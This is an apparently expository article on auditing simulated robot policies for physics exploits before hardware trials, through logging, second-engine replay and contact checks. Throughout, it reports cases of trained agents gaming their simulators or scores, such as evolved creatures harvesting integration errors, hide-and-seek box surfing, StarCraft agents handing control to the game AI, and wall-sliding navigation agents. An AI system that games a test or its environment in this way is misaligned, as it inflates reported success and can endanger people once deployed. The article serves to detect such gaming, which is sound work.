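# Detecting physics exploits in simulated robot policies before hardware trials

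## What physics exploits are and what can be checked before hardware

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a robot's sensors and chooses its next action. Engineers train policies in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once, before loading them onto a real machine. A physics engine, such as MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet, computes the simulated motion and contact. Every engine approximates, and some of the approximations are wrong in ways that raise a policy's score. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling inaccuracies, and that running it on hardware can then endanger the robot and people nearby.

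A physics exploit is behaviour whose success in simulation depends on a simulator error that the real robot cannot use. An engineer can look for one before any hardware trial by doing things in simulation that the real world does not allow, such as rerunning the same seconds, changing one setting, or reading every force. Which of these helps depends on where the error is in the simulator, so the simulation step is the place to start.

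### One step of a simulated robot

Two clocks run in a simulated robot. The physics step is the interval at which the engine updates the motion, and the control step is the longer interval at which the policy issues a new action. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, give typical values: 4 milliseconds per physics step in the manipulation benchmark RoboTwin, 2 in the benchmarks LIBERO and RoboCasa, with one policy action spanning tens of steps. The computation runs in this order:

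1. The policy reads its observation and outputs an action, for example a target angle for each joint.
2. An actuator model turns the action into torque. A common one is a simulated spring and damper that pulls the joint towards its target, perhaps with a cap on the torque.
3. Collision detection compares the shapes of the bodies and lists the contacts: which pairs touch, where, and how far they overlap. That overlap is the penetration depth, and between rigid bodies it ought to be zero.
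4. The solver computes the forces at those contacts, and the forces that hold the joints together. The contact model is the set of equations that defines the contact forces; the solver is the numerical method that approximately solves them.
5. The integrator uses all these forces to give every body a new velocity and a new position.

Items 2 to 5 repeat at every physics step. In one common form the last of them is

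$$v_{t+1} = v_t + h\,M^{-1}\left(\tau + J^\top f - c\right), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + h\,v_{t+1},$$

where $q$ and $v$ are the joint positions and velocities, $h$ is the physics step, $M$ holds the masses and inertias, $\tau$ is the actuator torque, $f$ the contact forces, $J^\top$ the matrix that converts those forces into joint torques, and $c$ collects gravity and the velocity-dependent terms. Errors can enter through nearly every symbol. A bad actuator model corrupts $\tau$, bad collision detection or a bad contact model corrupts $f$, and a value of $h$ that is too large for the motion corrupts the update even when all the forces are right.

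When two simulated bodies overlap, the physics engine has to separate them, and doing so moves them. MuJoCo spreads the separation over several physics steps. Zhou and colleagues describe PhysX as pushing the bodies apart within the step, up to a configurable top speed called the maximum depenetration velocity. In both engines, bodies that should only touch receive a push that no motor supplied.

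### What counts as an exploit

A behaviour is a physics exploit if its success depends on an error in the simulator, regardless of intent. The natural test is to correct the error, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the behaviour still works.

Training tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score higher, so it selects a movement that gains unphysical speed or force from an error in the physics engine just as it selects a good gait. The score comes from the same simulator that contains the error, so an exploit can score as high as a real skill.

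A flaw in the reward is one of three other problems that look like physics exploits in a results table. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, bodies of connected blocks with small neural networks driving the joints, and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Sims co-wrote, reports that the creatures grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. The physics was fine, since a tall tower falls over on Earth too, so a better engine would have changed nothing. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

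*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection published in August 2026, draws much the same line between gaming an objective and exploiting a weakness in the environment. Its environment category covers more than physics. It includes agents in the video game StarCraft II that ran out of the area where they had control, after which the game's built-in AI took over and won for them. It also includes a simulated humanoid whose trainers removed the rule that ended an episode when the torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell at once and propelled itself along on its hips with its feet off the ground. Dharna and colleagues count it among agents that exploited engine bugs, but they identify no physics error, and a real humanoid could also slide on its hips, if badly. Whether this was an exploit depends on whether the gliding survives a realistic coefficient of friction,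 which they don't report.

Ordinary modelling error is also different. Every simulator has some masses and friction values slightly off, and a policy that corrects itself from its sensors may never be affected. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report a useful pair of numbers from a four-legged robot. When their group moved the best gait found in simulation onto the real machine, its score differed by more than 100%. They also evolved gaits under a second criterion, a prediction, learned from a few tests on the real robot, of how accurately the simulator handles each kind of movement. For the good gaits from that search the difference was under 10%. The simulator was imperfect in both cases, so the error alone cannot explain the gap; the behaviour has to depend on it. (The first figure does not prove that the best gait was an exploit, since a merely fragile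 gait also loses its score on hardware.)

The last thing that can be mistaken for a physics exploit is a simulator fault that hurts the policy. In one RoboTwin episode that Zhou and colleagues analysed, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can correctly inside a basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. PhysX had registered an overlap between the can and the basket wall where the two did not touch, and had forced them apart violently. This is a contact artifact, meaning object motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity explains. Contact artifacts can help or hurt a policy, and the same fault can do both. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on the five worst-affected tasks also contained an artifact,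 16 of them on the can task, where a can that flies up may land back in the basket. Those 16 successes look more like luck than exploitation, but further training in that simulator would still reward the policy for them.

### Five classes of exploit

Sorting exploits by the part of the simulator that goes wrong gives five classes:

1. Energy gained from integration or solver error. The forces may be reasonable, but the numerical update leaves the bodies with more energy than anything put in.
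2. Collision-detection and overlap errors. The engine misses a contact, invents one, or lets bodies sink into each other and then shoves them apart.
3. Wrong contact-force laws. The engine finds the right contact and computes the wrong force for it: false friction, sticking, or a force that acts at a distance.
4. Actuators stronger or faster than the hardware. The simulated joint delivers a torque, speed or response that the real motor cannot.
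5. Effects that every simulator in use omits, such as link flex, backlash (the slack in a gear train) and heating.

The oldest well-documented cases of the first two classes again come from Sims's creatures. His simulator at first used the simple Euler method, which advances the position with the old velocity and the velocity with the old force. That worked for ordinary motion, but Lehman and colleagues recount that some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, so that integration errors accumulated into free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A mass on a spring shows why fast twitching worked. Under simple Euler, each step multiplies its energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$, where $h$ is the time step and $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the oscillation. With a 4-millisecond step, the energy grows by about 17% in a second at 1 hertz and about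 fiftyfold at 5 hertz. Robotics engines now mostly use more stable integrators, such as the one in the equation above, but a solver can also add energy that shouldn't be there. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots commonly "explode" in evolutionary robotics. The joints break apart numerically, and the main body travels off at high speed, which a distance score rewards.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in the collision code. When they brought the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, an error threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues describe a later, less direct case from work on soft robots by Cheney and others. To save computing time, that simulator used a longer timestep for bodies with fewer cells, and evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. With the longer timestep, the lowest cells sank into the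 ground before the engine detected the overlap and pushed them back out. These repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. The energy came from the overlap, so this exploit is a collision error, although the long timestep caused it. Real exploits often fit two classes in this way. Others cannot be classified from the available description. Robots in the video game NERO wiggled up vertical walls by using a little-known bug in the game's engine, but the anecdote does not record whether the engine computed the contact or the force incorrectly.

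The most famous case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world of movable boxes, ramps and walls. OpenAI, where the work was done, wrote that some of the resulting strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported". After 380 million episodes, the seekers were using a ramp to climb onto a box, then gripping the box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This box surfing works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it stands on the ground. MuJoCo computed the effects of that force correctly, but no motor could produce it, because a real robot needs something to push against. So it seems slightly off to call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, as Dharna and colleagues do. It belongs with the impossible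 actuators, and a second engine given the same self-applied force would show the same surfing.

Two other tricks from hide-and-seek do involve contact. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent them through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach them. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's post, seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. The first is plainly a collision and overlap error, and the second probably is too.

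Exploits of wrong contact-force laws are less well documented. Aljalbout and colleagues list the usual simplifications (contact at single points, linearised friction, spring-and-damper contact) and say these can produce spurious internal forces and unstable grasps. Zhou and colleagues found objects stuck to an open gripper in the benchmark RoboLab. This is a contact-force fault, and a policy that carried objects with an open gripper would be exploiting it.

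Errors in modeling actuators can be much less exotic than box surfing. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that motor torque scales with battery voltage. The voltage drops under load, so a policy that relies on full torque during a hard acceleration may need more than the robot can deliver. They also list links that bend and vibrate, joints with backlash, parts that wear and motors that change as they heat up. None of the anecdotes above involves these hardware effects, but exploits that depend on ignoring them are harder to spot than a creature popping into the air, because a gait that only works with perfectly stiff legs still looks like a good gait.

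Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next, fit the scheme badly because they have no contact list or solver to inspect. Policies can still exploit their errors, as they do in other simulators. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 case in which a policy trained inside a learned copy of the game Doom moved in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming.

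### What an auditor can record

A rollout is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. With a conventional engine an auditor can save nearly everything the simulator computed during it:

| Record | Contents | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| States | Pose and velocity of every body | Energy accounting; spotting sudden jumps in speed |
| Contacts | Touching pairs, impulse, penetration depth | Measuring overlap and contact force |
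| Applied torques | What the actuator model delivered at each joint | Comparison with the motor's limits; work done by the robot |
| Commands | Policy actions and joint targets, from the first step | Action replay, in the same engine or another |
| Solver settings | Physics step, iterations, depenetration limit, engine version, random seed | Reruns with a finer step or one setting changed |
| Video | Rendered frames | Human review |

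Action replay feeds recorded actions or motor commands back into a simulator without running the policy again, so it requires a complete record of them. The alternative is a closed-loop rerun, which requires the policy itself because it is a new rollout in which the policy reacts to the changed simulation.

The simulation should be recorded at every physics step. The can that left its basket at 22 metres per second did so between two camera frames, and a log kept once per control step could show the flight but miss the contact that started it. SimuGuard, an auditing tool built by Zhou and colleagues, saves the actuation before each physics step and the poses, velocities and contacts after it. It also saves any state that the benchmark's code changes between steps, such as a door joint set directly by a script, because a replay without those changes drifts from the original. In their check,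 all 59 tracked object trajectories were identical with the monitor on and off. Monitoring added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing for each 4-millisecond step, which is acceptable for an audit but probably too slow for training.

Commands and applied torques need separate columns in the log, because the actuator model converts one into the other and may do so incorrectly. Even a complete log contains only what the engine computed. If the simulated leg is perfectly rigid, the log has no bending data, and an auditor who wants to know how far the real leg would bend under the recorded forces has to get its stiffness from a datasheet or a bench test.

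## Replaying a policy in a second physics engine

An error in one engine's collision code or solver is unlikely to appear in the same form in an engine that other people wrote, so a policy that depends on the error should do worse in the second engine. To run this check, an auditor needs the trained policy, a model of the robot for each engine and a set of starting states. The auditor runs the policy from those states in both engines and compares the scores. Most of the work is making sure that any difference in scores comes from the physics.

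### Porting the policy

The export has to include more than the network's weights. A policy also depends on how training scaled its observations, how many past observations it reads, and the default pose to which it adds its actions. The second simulator then has to present the same robot, and these are the usual places where it doesn't:

1. Joint order. One engine may list a leg from hip to foot before starting on the next leg, while another lists every hip first. Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide to moving policies between PhysX and the engine Newton, solves this with a file that gives the joint names in both orders. A script uses the file to reorder observations and actions.
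2. Quaternions, the four numbers that encode a body's orientation. MuJoCo puts the scalar part first, and PhysX and Bullet put it last. An upright body is (1, 0, 0, 0) in MuJoCo, and the same numbers in the other convention describe a body lying upside down.
3. Masses and rotor inertia. A motor's rotor spins $N$ times faster than the joint it drives, where $N$ is the gear ratio, so it adds $N^2 J_m$ to the joint's inertia ($J_m$ is the rotor's own). Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, compute this term for every joint of the Booster T1 humanoid. They also take the joints' torque and speed limits from measured motor curves.
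4. Gains and action scaling. The gains are the stiffness and damping of the simulated spring that drives each joint. On the Booster T1 the joint target is the default angle plus 0.25 times the policy's output, so a port that forgets the factor makes every movement four times too large.
5. Delay and control rate. The same policy acts every 20 milliseconds, over four physics steps of 5. A second engine may need a different physics step, but the policy must still act every 20 milliseconds.

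Timing mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the public release of the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The release's evaluation code fed the network every joint command one step late, although the training code did not. Singh found the error by running the released network through separately written code.

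A setting in a configuration file may also never reach the engine. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that runs the same tasks in two engines, MuJoCoUni (MuJoCo adapted to run many simulations at once) and MotrixSim. When a task includes a randomised parameter that the chosen engine doesn't support, such as rotor inertia in MotrixSim, the system skips it and writes a line in the log. An auditor should therefore read the final values back from each engine.

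The auditor can catch many of these mistakes with a quick test before running any physics. The auditor puts both simulators in the same state and compares the observations and the policy's actions number by number. They should agree to within rounding error.

### Measuring the baseline difference

Two engines give different results even when the port is correct. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn that parameters fitted to a robot in one simulator may not carry over identically to another, because the two implement them differently. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) found that different engines did better on different tasks even after tuning to real data. So the auditor has to measure how much the engines differ when no policy is involved.

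In a drop test, the auditor releases the robot from a small height with its joints held in the default pose. Both engines should produce the same fall until touchdown, and a difference there points to gravity, the starting velocity or built-in air damping. Once the robot has settled, the upward forces from level ground should add up to its weight. For Singh's 57.03-kilogram MuJoCo model of ANYmal D, that is about 559 newtons, and any other total means that a mass is wrong. The bounce and settling time depend on the contact models and will differ even in a perfect port, so they belong in the baseline.

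For a one-joint step, the auditor fixes the trunk in the air, switches gravity off and suddenly moves one joint's target. With the other joints held still, the joint should follow

$$(I + N^2 J_m)\,\ddot q = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint angle, $q^{*}$ the target, $I$ the inertia of whatever the joint moves, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ the stiffness and damping gains. If the wrong joint moves, the order is wrong. A longer wait before it moves reveals a delay. The initial acceleration, $k_p(q^{*}-q)/(I+N^2J_m)$, exposes a wrong gain or a missing rotor. Singh's calibration settled on a rotor term of 0.02 kg m². On a joint that moves a leg segment with an inertia of 0.05 (a made-up but reasonable figure), leaving the rotor out would raise the initial acceleration by 40%.

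Neither test involves a whole walking robot, so the auditor should also run a second policy as a control, ideally one that already works on the real machine. If the robot falls under that policy in the second engine, the fault is almost certainly in the port or the engine, and the new policy's score there means little. Singh had no robot and used the walking policy that the Robotic World Model's developers had released. Singh required this policy to walk in the MuJoCo model before testing anything else, and it fell in 1 of 80 episodes. Its error in tracking the commanded speed was 0.069 metres per second, against 0.072 in the developers' recording. This is a good test of the port, but a policy with a record on hardware would provide a stronger one.

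### Running the episodes

The auditor can now rerun the new policy closed-loop in both engines, with the same starting states, commands and scoring code. The useful measurements are success, tracking error, speed and falls, because a problem may show up in one but not in another.

The UniLab experiments gave a mostly clean result. For each of four tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid, Jia and colleagues took one policy trained in MotrixSim and one trained in MuJoCoUni, and ran each for 100 episodes in both engines without retraining. An episode counted as a success if it finished without early termination. In flat walking, a dance and a flip off a wall, every policy had a success rate of 1.00 in both engines. In the fourth task, a shuttle run, the policy trained in MotrixSim dropped from 1.00 in that engine to 0.92 in MuJoCoUni, and the policy trained in MuJoCoUni dropped from 0.97 in that engine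 to 0.91 in MotrixSim. The first drop is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007), but the second could be (p ≈ 0.13).

The wall flip shows why success rate alone is not enough. Transferring the policy between engines did not change its success rate, but the average error in joint position rose from 4.5 to 6.0 centimetres in one direction and from 4.3 to 6.2 centimetres in the other.

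Counting falls alone can also mislead. In one of Singh's experiments, two of nine simulators produced policies that never fell in MuJoCo because they stood still and ignored every command. The original score, the training reward recomputed from MuJoCo's states, ranked these two simulators third and fourth. Singh replaced it with a score based on how closely the robot follows its commanded speed. The developers' policy scores 0.942 on this measure, and standing still scores 0.069.

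Transferring policies in both directions, as UniLab does, takes twice the work but makes the results easier to interpret. A policy trained in the second engine shows that the task is possible there. An exploit should also make the results lopsided, because the policy from the faulty engine fails in the sound one, while a policy from the sound engine may still work in the faulty one. The shuttle-run losses are small and similar in both directions, which looks like ordinary disagreement between engines.

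The comparison also isolates the engine's effect only if nothing else changes. *PhySA* (2026), a study of rewards for humanoid walking, moved a policy to Isaac Lab with the same task and robot body, and the policy's smoothness changed by 2.2%, within noise. Another experiment in the study changed both the physics engine and the robot's body, so its result could not be attributed to either one.

However, matching everything also copies the training simulator's mistakes. If its motors are too strong and the auditor copies them, an exploit of those motors will also work in the second engine. Chen and colleagues sensibly test in two steps. They first run the Booster T1's policy in MuJoCo, as an independent engine, and then run the exported policy in Webots with the robot model and interface meant for deployment. A failure that appears only in Webots could come from the model, the interface or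 the physics, but this second test can reveal a mistake that the MuJoCo port inherited from training. They give no scores for either step, so how much the two tests catch is unknown.

### Why recorded actions drift apart

Replaying the recorded actions in the second engine would be simpler than rerunning the policy in closed loop, but the replay soon stops being informative once the robot makes contact. Suppose a foot touches down one physics step earlier in the second engine. The impulse is slightly different, so the trunk tilts slightly differently, and the next recorded action responds to a tilt the robot doesn't have. In a closed-loop rerun, the policy would correct this error because it would respond to the actual tilt.

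Balance makes the error grow quickly. If a humanoid behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum with its mass at height $l$ above the feet, a small offset $x_0$ grows as

$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right).$$

If $l$ is 1 metre, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to about 1 centimetre after one second and 26 centimetres after two. Any humanoid that needs active balance will fall over in such a replay, whether or not its policy uses an exploit.

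Singh's measurements show the same drift on a four-legged robot, which is more forgiving. Singh replayed recorded joint targets in the MuJoCo model and compared the error with that of a forecast that the robot's state never changes. After one control step the replay's error was 0.09, against 0.16 for the no-change forecast (in units of each quantity's normal spread). After 24 steps, just under half a second and a little less than one stride, it was 0.23 against 0.64. By 100 steps, or two seconds, the replay was worse than the no-change forecast, at 1.04 against 0.69. Yet the developers' policy walks well in the same MuJoCo model when it can react. Replaying motor torques would usually go wrong even sooner, because with joint targets a simulated spring still pulls each joint back.

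Action replay is still useful within the original engine, where it can reproduce an episode exactly. Zhou and colleagues use it this way to examine a suspicious contact before changing one setting. It also works between engines over short windows. The auditor sets the second engine to the recorded state just before a suspicious contact, replays a few control steps and sees whether the object still jumps. The window has to start before the bodies overlap, or the second engine will have to resolve an overlap it did not create.

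Replay is also a complete test for a behaviour that doesn't use its sensors. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved ball kicks for the small humanoid Nao as fixed sequences of joint angles, using the simulator V-REP with the Bullet engine. Eaton then ran ten of the kicks in Webots, which uses the Open Dynamics Engine. Only five were stable there, and four of those five also worked on the real robot, at reduced speed.

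### Sorting a failure

When a policy fails in the second engine, the auditor has to find out why, and an exploit is only one of the possible reasons. The policy may also be fragile but honest: it relies on nothing impossible, but its balance or timing is so tight that any change upsets it. These tests help to tell the cases apart:

| Test | Porting mistake | Fragile but honest | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
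| Give the policy the same state in both simulators | Actions often differ | Actions match | Actions match |
| Run the control policy in the second engine | It usually fails too | It works | It works |
| Add small pushes and parameter changes in the training engine | Policy usually copes | Success drops quickly | Policy may cope well |
| Find where the two runs separate | Within the first few steps | At different moments in different episodes | At the same movement or contact each time |
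| Correct the suspected error in the training engine | No change | Little change | The behaviour stops working |

Every row in the table is a rule of thumb except the last, which follows from the definition of an exploit. A second engine can usually reveal a suspicious movement, but proving that the movement is an exploit requires evidence from the training engine.

The second engine can also be wrong. If an auditor had used PhysX as the second engine, the can that it threw out of a basket would have counted against any policy being tested. So the auditor should check both failed and successful episodes for contact artifacts.

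Published results rarely include enough to do this sorting. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Unitree G1 policies to imitate 14 recorded motions. An attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. Policies trained only in Isaac Sim succeeded in 95.7% of attempts there and 3.6% in MuJoCo, a drop that could easily be mistaken for widespread exploitation. But policies trained in Isaac Gym also fell from 100% there to 32.1% in Isaac Sim, although both simulators run PhysX. Settings, software versions or the interface can evidently cause large losses without a change of engine family. The policies in this comparison also trained without any randomised physical parameters, so fragility seems the best guess for most of the loss, but confirming it would require a control policy.

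### The ANYmal D audit

Singh's main experiment is a much clearer example of replay catching an exploit. The training simulator was a neural network of the Robotic World Model type, which Singh rebuilt from the released recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh trained a policy inside each of three such networks, without access to MuJoCo, and then ran the policies in the MuJoCo model. At most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall inside the networks, while all 80 episodes in MuJoCo did.

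The control policy had fallen in 1 of 80 episodes in the same MuJoCo model, and a policy trained in the developers' released network fell in 10%, so a broken port cannot explain the failures. The three failing policies nevertheless earned higher average returns inside their networks (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the policy from the released network did (2.07).

Singh's diagnosis starts with the recording. The robot never falls in it, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no falls to learn from. When Singh gave the networks the true history leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies then moved into states and commands that the recording did not cover, 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy (1.9 times for the policy from the released network). The recording also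 contains only 21 stretches of constant velocity command, and just 12.8% of the commands used in training lay close to one of them. Training therefore found behaviour that the network scored highly because it had not learned to predict falls.

A common remedy is to train several predictors and penalise the policy wherever they disagree. Singh tried this with five predictors on the same data. Of the two resulting policies, one stood still and the other fell in every episode.

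Checking the networks' predictions would not have given reliable warning either. In a later experiment, Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on MuJoCo data. Every copy predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed in MuJoCo. Running the developers' policy inside each network was a much better way to predict which ones would produce walking policies. This could be partly because it measures how far a copy has moved from the network in which that policy learned to walk.

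The result is limited evidence for the check in general. A network that cannot predict a fall has a much larger error than PhysX or MuJoCo is likely to have, so the experiment shows that a second engine catches a gross error, but not how often one would catch a policy that gains a little speed from a flaw in contact handling. Singh also had no hardware and used the MuJoCo results in place of a test on the robot.

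### Training in several engines

If a second engine exposes exploits, training could include it from the start. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, proposed this for evolved controllers, building on Boeing's 2009 thesis. According to Eaton, their method runs each candidate controller in several physics engines in parallel and combines the results into one fitness score.

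How much this discourages an exploit depends on how the scores combine. Suppose training averages the reward over three engines, and a trick gains $g$ in one and loses $c$ in each of the other two. The trick still raises the average whenever $g > 2c$. If training used the lowest of the three rewards instead, a trick that works in only one engine could not raise the score. Averaging is also weak against a policy with some memory, which might identify the engine from how its joints respond and use the trick only where it works, avoiding the loss elsewhere.

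PolySim applies the idea to reinforcement learning by training a policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. A shared interface matches friction, gains, masses and physics steps as closely as each simulator allows, and converts units and action ranges. Using all three simulators adds little time. One round of training takes 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for Genesis, the slowest, alone. Lei and colleagues then tested the policy in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. Its success rate was about 56%, 52.8 percentage points higher than after training in Isaac Sim alone.

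The 52.8-point gain overstates the method's benefit because it is measured against Isaac Sim, the weakest of the three starting points. Isaac Gym alone gave 50%, so the gain over the best single simulator was 6.4 points. Adding a simulator doesn't always help. Isaac Sim and Genesis together reached 10% in MuJoCo, slightly below Genesis alone at 12%. In a test on five motions, training in the simulators one after another improved performance by a few points in Isaac Sim and Genesis but reduced it in MuJoCo, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned earlier.

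Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines can be closer to reality than any engine in it. The proof assumes that some weighted mixture is closer to the real robot's behaviour than each engine alone. This assumption is plausible when the engines' errors point in different directions, such as when one engine's contacts are too soft and another's are too hard. Mixing can't correct an error that every engine shares, such as treating the robot's links as perfectly rigid.

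Morgenstein and colleagues train policies for the Apollo humanoid in two simulators in sequence. They argue that a large robot needs stiff joints to hold itself up, but that stiff joints make the random movements of early training repeatedly hit the torque limits. They first train a policy in a simplified Isaac Lab model with soft joints, no joint friction, no delay and no limits on torque or speed. A second network learns to predict the robot's next pose under that policy. They then train a new policy in a MuJoCo model validated against the real robot, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and run this new policy on the hardware.

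The first policy could exploit its unlimited motors, but little of that exploitation should survive, because only the motion carries over and the MuJoCo robot has to produce it with realistic joints. The position paper reports that the transfer to hardware worked but gives no success rates. MuJoCo effectively filters out errors in the Isaac Lab model here, but it cannot independently check the final policy, because that policy trained in MuJoCo and may depend on MuJoCo's own errors.

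A good score in any engine that has shaped the policy is a result of selection, so it cannot also be evidence about the policy. Less direct use has a similar effect. If engineers pick the best of 20 saved policies by MuJoCo score, or use failures in Webots to adjust the next round of training, as Booster Lab allows, those engines gradually become part of the tuning. A held-out engine is one that played no part in training or tuning. Singh's MuJoCo model is a good example because its physical constants were fixed before any of the audited policies existed.

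## What agreement between simulators shows, and the assumptions they share

A policy that still works in a held-out engine has passed the check, but this is evidence that it will work on hardware only to the extent that the engine predicts real results. Two engines can also agree because both are wrong in the same way.

### How well a second simulator predicts

In one large test, reported in *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that steer a self-driving car from camera images. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on plain simulated images and once on images altered to look like photographs, which gave six networks. The networks drove in BeamNG, a simulator where car bodies deform, and in Udacity, where they are rigid and PhysX computes the motion. A search program generated 10,260 test roads in all, and the researchers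 reran the roads from each simulator in the other.

They then grouped similar roads by the number and sharpness of their curves. For each group they multiplied the failure rate in one simulator by the failure rate in the other, and compared this product with the failure rate in a third simulator, a detailed copy of a 1:16 scale electric car called Donkey Car. No real car drove the test roads, so the study measures how well two simulators predict a third. (An earlier study had found that steering angles in the copy followed the same distribution as those of the physical car.)

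The product correlated with the third simulator's failure rates at between 0.42 and 0.71, depending on the network. For four of the six networks, this was slightly better than either simulator alone. Averaged over all six, the correlation was 0.55 for the product, 0.54 for BeamNG alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. The benefit of using both is protection against relying on the worse simulator, since a tester usually can't know beforehand which one is better.

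Multiplying the failure rates makes sense when time on a test track is scarce, because it picks out the failures that occur in both simulators. It would be a bad rule for finding exploits. A policy that exploits its training engine may never fail there and always fail in the second engine, which makes the product zero. An auditor should investigate every failure in the second engine, including those that don't occur in the training engine. The six networks had also trained on images from all three simulators, so neither BeamNG nor Udacity was a held-out engine.

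Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* describes a smaller study in which driving policies were trained in CARLA, a detailed simulator, then run in the much simpler Gym Duckietown and finally on a small wheeled robot. Performance in Gym Duckietown gave a useful estimate of performance on the robot, but not one reliable enough to replace real tests. Training in Gym Duckietown and testing in CARLA worked much less well.

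The second simulator apparently doesn't have to be more realistic than the first. Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari tested this in 2020 with robot swarms. In an earlier experiment, neural-network controllers had beaten controllers assembled from ready-made behaviours in simulation, then lost to them on the real robots. Ligot and Birattari replaced the real robots with a second simulation, which they called pseudo-reality, and saw the same reversal. They saw it again when they swapped the two simulations. This is encouraging for an auditor who has only a cruder simulator. However, the two simulations differed in sensor and motor noise rather than contact physics, so the result is about controllers that fit one simulation too closely, which is closer to fragility than to a physics exploit.

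The best evidence from a real robot comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), though a second simulator might well have missed the exploit it describes. The researchers scanned a lab room containing cardboard obstacles and rebuilt it in the simulator Habitat. Nine navigation agents, each trained to drive to a given point, made 405 runs in the real room on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and 405 matching runs in simulation. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates varied widely in the lab, and the correlation between the two sets of rates was only 0.18.

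One cause was that agents in Habitat slid along a wall after driving into it and kept going, while the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The efficiency score also treated each slide as a straight line between its endpoints, even if that line went through the wall, so an agent could appear to beat the shortest possible path. With sliding turned off and no motor noise in the test simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for efficiency. Of the 36 pairs of agents, the number that simulation ranked in the wrong order by efficiency fell from 9 to 5.

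These improved figures are probably optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and kept the one that correlated best with the same real runs, using only nine agents. The best combination had no motor noise, although real robots are noisy, which suggests that their noise model was poor. On the real robot, the agents trained with sliding had an average efficiency of 0.61, against 0.55 for those trained without it, although the two groups also differed in training noise. Sliding inflated the simulated scores, but it is less clear how much it harmed the agents themselves.

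According to Kadian and colleagues, sliding along walls was on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab as well as Habitat, and was common in Gibson and AI2-THOR. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) likewise calls sliding a default in many physics simulators, and turns it off. An auditor who moved a wall-sliding agent from Habitat to one of these other simulators would probably have seen it slide there too, and passed it.

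Newer work has done more to widen the range of tasks than to settle whether agreement between simulators predicts results on hardware. The humanoid transfers of 2025 and 2026 described above cover harder motions than any of these studies, but their cross-engine scores only compare simulators with each other. There is even less evidence for robot hands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods and found that almost half train by reinforcement learning in a GPU simulator, and nearly all of those use the same one.

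### The contact conditions that engines relax

Physics engines differ most in how they model contact, so a second engine has the best chance of exposing an exploit that depends on contact. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet et al., 2023) describes three conditions that an ideal contact between rigid bodies obeys. In these conditions, $\lambda_N$ is the contact force perpendicular to the surface, $\lambda_T$ is the friction force along it, $c_N$ and $c_T$ are the speeds at which the contact point separates and slides, and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient.

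1. The Signorini condition, $0 \le \lambda_N \perp c_N \ge 0$. Touching bodies do not move into each other, the surface can push but not pull, and the push ends as soon as they separate. (The sign $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero.)
2. Coulomb's law, $\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\lambda_N$. Friction can be no larger than a fixed fraction of the force pressing the bodies together.
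3. Maximum dissipation, $\lambda_T = -\mu\lambda_N\, c_T/\|c_T\|$ during sliding. Friction points exactly against the motion and removes as much energy as Coulomb's law allows.

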